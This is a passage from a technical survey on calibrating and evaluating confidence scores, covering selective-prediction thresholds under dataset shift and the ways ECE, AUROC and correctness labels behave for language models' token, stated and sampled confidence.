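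Gogulapati applied such bounds to a network with 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gogulapati fixed a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the 1,000 calibration labels, computed a bound for each, and, from those with a bound below 5%, chose the threshold with the highest coverage. With entropy as the uncertainty score, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The observed error rate was well below 5% because the bound accounts for chance variation in the calibration sample. Gogulapati tested one trained network on clean images only and states that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data.

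### How a shift breaks the threshold

The cost formula and the confidence bounds both assume that a given confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in use as it did during calibration. Suppose predictions with confidence 0.95 are right 95% of the time at one hospital but 80% of the time at another. If an error costs €500 and a review costs €50, accepting one of these predictions costs €25 on average at the first hospital and €100 at the second. The threshold of 0.90 accepts them at both hospitals, although reviewing them would cost less at the second.

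Abstaining also becomes less effective under shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that as image corruption grew more severe, the accuracy of accepted predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. Rabanser and Papernot list shift as one source of this gap and suggest tests for detecting it.

Zhou and Wang isolated the effect on guaranteed thresholds by simulating six groups with different error rates and score ranges. They set thresholds so that the error rate should exceed its limit in at most 10% of trials. When calibration and test data both contained all six groups, the error rate exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it did so in 9% to 30% of trials. Coverage hardly changed (0.62 against 0.64 at a 10% error limit), so it would not have revealed the problem.

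On real recordings of machine sounds, with a loose limit of 40%, the threshold exceeded the limit in 63% of trials that tested on valves without calibrating on them, and in none of the others. A threshold based on a mixture of groups guarantees the limit only on average over that mixture. Zhou and Wang also tried setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. This reduced failures in the simulation to at most 7%, but coverage at the 10% limit fell from 0.62 to 0.02.

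The thyroid study shows what a broken threshold looks like in a clinical setting. Sadib and colleagues fixed their thresholds on one collection of scans and applied them unchanged to 614 scans from another:

| | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Scans sent to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Benign nodules recommended for biopsy | 10.4% | 22.0% |

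The rise in referrals is partly appropriate, because a selective system should refer unfamiliar scans more often. But its remaining recommendations were much less precise. Malignant nodules were rarer in the new collection (38%, compared with 71% in the original). If the model's rates for each class had stayed the same, this change alone would have lowered precision to about 83%. The rest of the drop reflects worse performance, including twice the rate of unnecessary biopsy recommendations.

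A new site can check a threshold without labelling every prediction. If staff label 59 randomly chosen predictions that the system accepted at that site and all are correct, they can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted predictions is below 5%. If they decide in advance to allow one error, they need to label 93 predictions.

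## Applying the metrics to language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token, but no single number in this process is its confidence in the answer. The answers also don't come from a fixed list, and "Paris" and "It's Paris" may both be correct. An evaluator therefore has to choose how to obtain a confidence for each answer and how to decide whether the answer is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the formulas for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are then the same as for an image classifier.

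When a language model writes free text instead of choosing from K classes, its confidence no longer has a lower limit of 1/K. The definition of an OOD input also has to change, because a model that can write anything has no classes missing from its possible outputs. The nearest equivalent is a question with no right answer.

### Where the confidence comes from

The most direct source of a confidence score is the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.65. Longer answers get lower products, so many researchers use the geometric mean, which is 0.87 here. On a multiple-choice question, they can apply softmax to the logits of the option letters alone, which turns the model into an ordinary classifier with one class per option.

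For longer answers, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ask the model whether its own answer is correct and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No":

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The evaluator can also estimate confidence without access to the probabilities, by asking the model to state a percentage or by repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agree. An evaluator with access to the network's internal values can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict confidence from them.

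A language model's calibration results can vary greatly with the source of its confidence scores. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. In a smaller test without answer options, the mean token probability had an ECE of 0.537. Hedging phrases such as "probably", which the researchers converted to probabilities using human ratings, did slightly better at 0.490.

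Even one source can give different results for the same answers. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed, and measured the token probability of the answer after different prompts. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set:

| Text before the answer | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
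|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE is almost the same in both rows, but the errors are in opposite directions. With the question alone, mean confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations, and with the original prompt it was above accuracy in all 20. The rise in AUROC shows that the prompt also changed how the answers ranked.

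The models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, which is higher than that of the token probabilities in the first row but not in the second. The better of the two sources changed in eight of the 20 combinations, both by ECE and by AUROC, counting only differences that the confidence intervals supported. The wording of the instruction caused most of this change, so a report that compares token probabilities with stated confidence should give the exact text that came before the answer.

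Stated confidence also depends on how the evaluator asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass when a wrong answer would lose two points. Rank correlations between the formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a number of at least 90 in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, but passed on 27% of those questions in the answer-or-pass format.

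### Stated confidence uses a few round numbers

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked the model Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews and state its confidence. The model stated only eight confidence values over the whole dataset: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It stated exactly 95% for more than half of its answers.

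With ten equal-width bins, these eight values leave at least half the bins empty. Several of them lie exactly on a bin boundary, so ECE can depend on whether the code puts 0.90 in the lower or upper bin. An evaluator can avoid both problems by treating each stated value as its own group and comparing it with the accuracy of the answers that received it.

Repeated confidence values create ties in AUROC. Suppose a model states 95% confidence for 60% of its correct answers and 40% of its errors. Then 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the pairs of a correct answer and an error are tied. Each tie counts one half, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.88, however well the other values separate correct answers from errors.

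Ties matter even more for the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. Suppose a method gives 70% of answers the same top confidence, and 75% of those answers are right. No threshold can split this group, so accuracy stays at 75% until the system rejects all of it. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. If code draws a straight line to that endpoint, the group counts as 87.5% accurate on average.

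Merdjanovska and colleagues compared straight lines with steps for five sources of confidence, averaging over four datasets. A higher area is better.

| Source of confidence | Share of answers with one of the five commonest values | Area, straight lines | Area, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four answers | 100% | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence for the two best guesses | 93% | 0.757 | 0.731 |
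| Stated confidence, averaged over four answers | 45% | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability | 0% | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement is the best method with straight lines and the worst with steps, although the confidences are the same in both cases. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps but found that published code often uses straight lines.

Round numbers also limit which rejection thresholds a user can choose. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of the answers and gave an accuracy of 97.9%. The next available threshold gave more than 98% but rejected 39.7%. Merdjanovska and colleagues obtained finer values by averaging over the digits that the model might have written. If the model gives the tens digit 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3, and is certain of the units digit 5, the result is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 5 = 92. With these values, a user could reach 98%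 accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers. However, the finer values did not improve calibration, as average ECE over the four datasets hardly changed (0.234 against 0.235).

Training can lower ECE without spreading out a model's stated confidence values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 0.5. They then trained one model with a reward for correct answers and a Brier penalty on its stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. In this kind of training, a model gets feedback only on the confidence values it produces, so it has little chance to learn when a low value would be right. Fine-tuning the model first on examples with evenly spread confidences improved both calibration and discrimination.

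### Agreement depends on the number of samples

If an evaluator asks the same question k times, the share of responses that match a given answer can take only k + 1 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/k. When the evaluator scores the most common answer, zero is impossible too. With two samples, the only possible confidences are then 0.5 and 1, and the AUROC reduces to

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of correct answers with agreement − share of errors with agreement)

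If both samples agree on 90% of the questions the model gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, the AUROC is 0.70.

Drawing more samples leaves fewer ties in agreement. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. On mathematics, the average AUROC of agreement rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. Adding samples can also change the most common answer, so these AUROCs are not all computed on the same errors. Averaging agreement with stated confidence gave an AUROC of 0.842 with two samples, higher than either measure alone with eight. Part of this gain may come from breaking ties, because stated confidence can separate questions on which both samples agree.

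Estimating confidence from only a few samples also adds noise, which ECE measures as miscalibration. If a model would give a certain answer 80% of the time in the long run, ten samples will all give that answer about one time in nine, and the measured confidence will then be 1.0 instead of 0.8. Studies that compare agreement between samples with other sources of confidence should state the number of samples, k, and how much computation they used, since ten samples take about ten times as much as one.

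### Who decides whether an answer is correct?

Some answers are easy to check, such as a multiple-choice letter or the output of a program. For free-form answers, evaluators may compare the text with a reference answer using a rule, such as counting shared words, or ask another language model whether the two match. Both methods mislabel some answers, and these errors affect every metric that uses correctness labels.

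Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random mistakes. If each label is wrong with probability p, independently of everything else, then

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If 10% of the labels are wrong and half the answers are correct, a true AUROC of 0.85 gives a measured AUROC of 0.78. The drop is larger when the classes are less balanced, because mislabelled answers make up more of the smaller class. For a model with 90% accuracy, half of the answers labelled incorrect would actually be correct, and the measured AUROC would be 0.67.

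Measured calibration also gets worse. A calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 would appear to be right 82% of the time, so its measured ECE would be 0.08 instead of 0.

Changing the method for grading answers can affect calibration much more than ranking. In one test in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap rule marked 25.9% of a model's answers as correct, while a judge model marked 54.6%. The AUROC of an uncertainty score changed only from 0.571 to 0.599, with overlapping 95% intervals. If the mean confidence had been 0.60, it would have exceeded accuracy by 0.34 under the word-overlap rule and by 0.05 under the judge model.

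Random labelling mistakes affect all of a model's confidence scores in the same way, but a bias shared by the labels and a confidence score is a more serious problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examines such a bias, caused by answer length. Some word-overlap rules mark long answers as wrong too often, and the product of token probabilities is also lower for long answers, so this score appears to detect errors when it is partly measuring length. In tests on four models and four datasets, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score under several such rules, but came last when language models judged the answers.

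Santilli and colleagues also collected human judgements of 450 answers and found that the judge models agreed with people best. They still recommend checking a judge against human labels on each new task, and warn against using the same model both as the judge and in the confidence method. As a similar precaution, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses different judges for its training and test data.

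Researchers can also favour a method, even unintentionally, by their choice of correctness rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the rule that made each uncertainty method look best. One method, which uses the lowest token probability in the answer as the confidence, ranked in the top three in 12.5% of tests under their reference labels and in 50% under the most favourable rule. They recommend computing AUROC separately with several judges and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the variation in the estimate.

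### Similar ECE, different information

In October 2026, Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals from five Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. The stated signal was one of the five labels, converted to a probability. The behavioural signal was agreement among ten sampled answers. The internal signal came from a probe that read the network's values before the model began to answer. The researchers trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, not whether the answer would be right.

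After recalibration, the ECEs on the pooled test data were 0.036 for stated, 0.043 for behavioural and 0.037 for internal confidence. The 95% interval for the difference between the best and the worst was −0.016 to 0.027, so the study found no clear difference in calibration. However, the three signals covered different questions, because Ghosh and colleagues excluded each signal wherever it failed their checks.

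All three signals were available for 842 questions. On these, the results were:

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Behavioural | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On the same questions, behavioural confidence has about twice the ECE of stated confidence, so the apparent tie in ECE does not hold. But behavioural confidence also has twice the resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels. The higher resolution outweighs the worse calibration and gives behavioural confidence the best Brier score. Only 28% of the answers were correct, and recalibrated stated confidence stayed close to that average, much like toy model A. Even the behavioural signal's resolution is less than a third of the maximum,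 which a signal would reach by separating every right answer from every wrong one.

The matched questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations of model and question set. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated each combination separately, so part of each signal's resolution may come from some combinations being harder than others. The twofold difference therefore may not hold within a single set of questions. The models also all belong to one family and have at most seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

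### What weak discrimination costs

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) estimates how many correct answers a language model would have to withhold to avoid most of its errors. The paper reports that published AUROCs for detecting errors on factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. One study it cites found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

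They then simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong, with confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5%, the system had to discard 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to discard about 28% of them, and this share fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or higher.

The result depends on how the simulation defines the error rate. Yona and colleagues use the generalized risk from AUGRC, so their 5% limit is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Out of 100 questions, their system gives about 36 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, so 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the 5% limit applied only to the answers given, the system would have to discard about 97% of its correct answers, assuming the same confidence distributions.

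How much a model must give up to meet a strict limit also depends on the shape of its confidence distributions. Yona and colleagues drew the confidences from two overlapping beta distributions, chosen to resemble published results, and then recalibrated them. Another model with the same AUROC but differently shaped distributions could give up less.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate facts from errors perfectly, and suggest that models express doubt in their answers instead of withholding them. AUROC can still exceed the range of 0.70 to 0.85, at least on mixed tasks. Xie and colleagues raised a small model's average AUROC on seven tasks from 0.806 to 0.879 by fine-tuning it on training data for those tasks. Del and colleagues combined stated confidence with agreement among eight samples and got an average of 0.884 on mathematics, but only 0.770 on the humanities.

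### Should AUROC or calibration come first?

In March 2026, Del and colleagues chose AUROC as their main metric because the scales of their confidence scores were arbitrary. Models often state confidence percentages that are too high, and the possible agreement scores depend on the number of samples. A developer with labelled data can correct these scales later.

In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued instead for prioritizing calibration over AUROC. Chatbot users see only the text and the confidence it expresses, and they have no labelled data for correcting that confidence. Software agents may also act on a confidence without checking it, and AUROC cannot detect overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports on models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They want every benchmark to publish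 a calibration score beside its main result.

However, one of their arguments is about discrimination rather than calibration. They compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, and prefer the one whose confidence is lower on its errors. They acknowledge that a model with constant confidence can also be calibrated, although its confidence doesn't separate errors from correct answers.

Xie and colleagues found that two models had similar AUROCs but very different ECEs on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Qwen3-4B had an AUROC of 0.809 and an ECE of 0.182, while GLM4-9B had an AUROC of 0.827 and an ECE of 0.016. A developer who can recalibrate might be happy with either model, but someone who uses the raw confidences would be much better off with GLM4-9B.

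As with image classifiers, the best main metric depends on the use. Calibration is better when users see the confidence percentages directly, and ranking is better when a system sends uncertain questions to a stronger model or a person. For deciding which answers to withhold, Yona and colleagues consider both metrics too coarse and recommend plotting the correct answers kept against the errors let through at every threshold.

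### What counts as dataset shift?

With an image classifier, the evaluator knows the training set and can choose test data that differ from it. A language model may have been trained on much of the public web, so an evaluator often cannot tell whether a question, or something very similar, was in its training data. Researchers therefore usually define shift relative to the smaller dataset they used to fine-tune the model or calibrate its confidence. This tests whether the fine-tuning or calibration transfers to other questions, but not how the model behaves on material that is entirely new to it.

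*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains models on one set of factual questions and tests them on another in the same answer format. Label smoothing failed badly in this test, with a calibration error of up to 1.0. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state calibrated confidence on mathematics problems and tests them on science and trivia questions. Calibration improved on those questions too, although substantial errors remained.

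*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) measures how much shift can worsen calibration in two small models that were fine-tuned to choose among listed options and then temperature-scaled. ECE was 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar kinds of task, but 0.08 to 0.17 on tasks from other domains. Fine-tuning and scaling still reduced the smaller model's average ECE under shift from 0.289 to 0.087. The tests also included cases where none of the ordinary options was right. Accuracy fell by only four or five points because the models could often choose "none of the above". Adding that option turns what would have been an OOD input into one with a correct answer.

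Changing the language is a cleaner test because a translated question has the same content. Terranova and colleagues used the same professionally translated questions in seven languages and found that calibration was best in English on average. ECE differed statistically significantly between English and every other language except French, and language was still associated with calibration after they controlled for accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a correction on some languages and tests it on others. The corrected confidence scores had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities, but the method's statistical guarantee no longer applies under dataset shift.

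Discrimination also varies by subject. In the study by Del and colleagues, stated confidence with one sample per question had an average AUROC of 0.792 on business questions but 0.574 on law questions, barely better than chance.

Harder questions can cause a gap between a language model's confidence and its accuracy, as blur and noise do in image classifiers. Wang and colleagues compared the results of one model, which had been trained to improve its calibration, on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.
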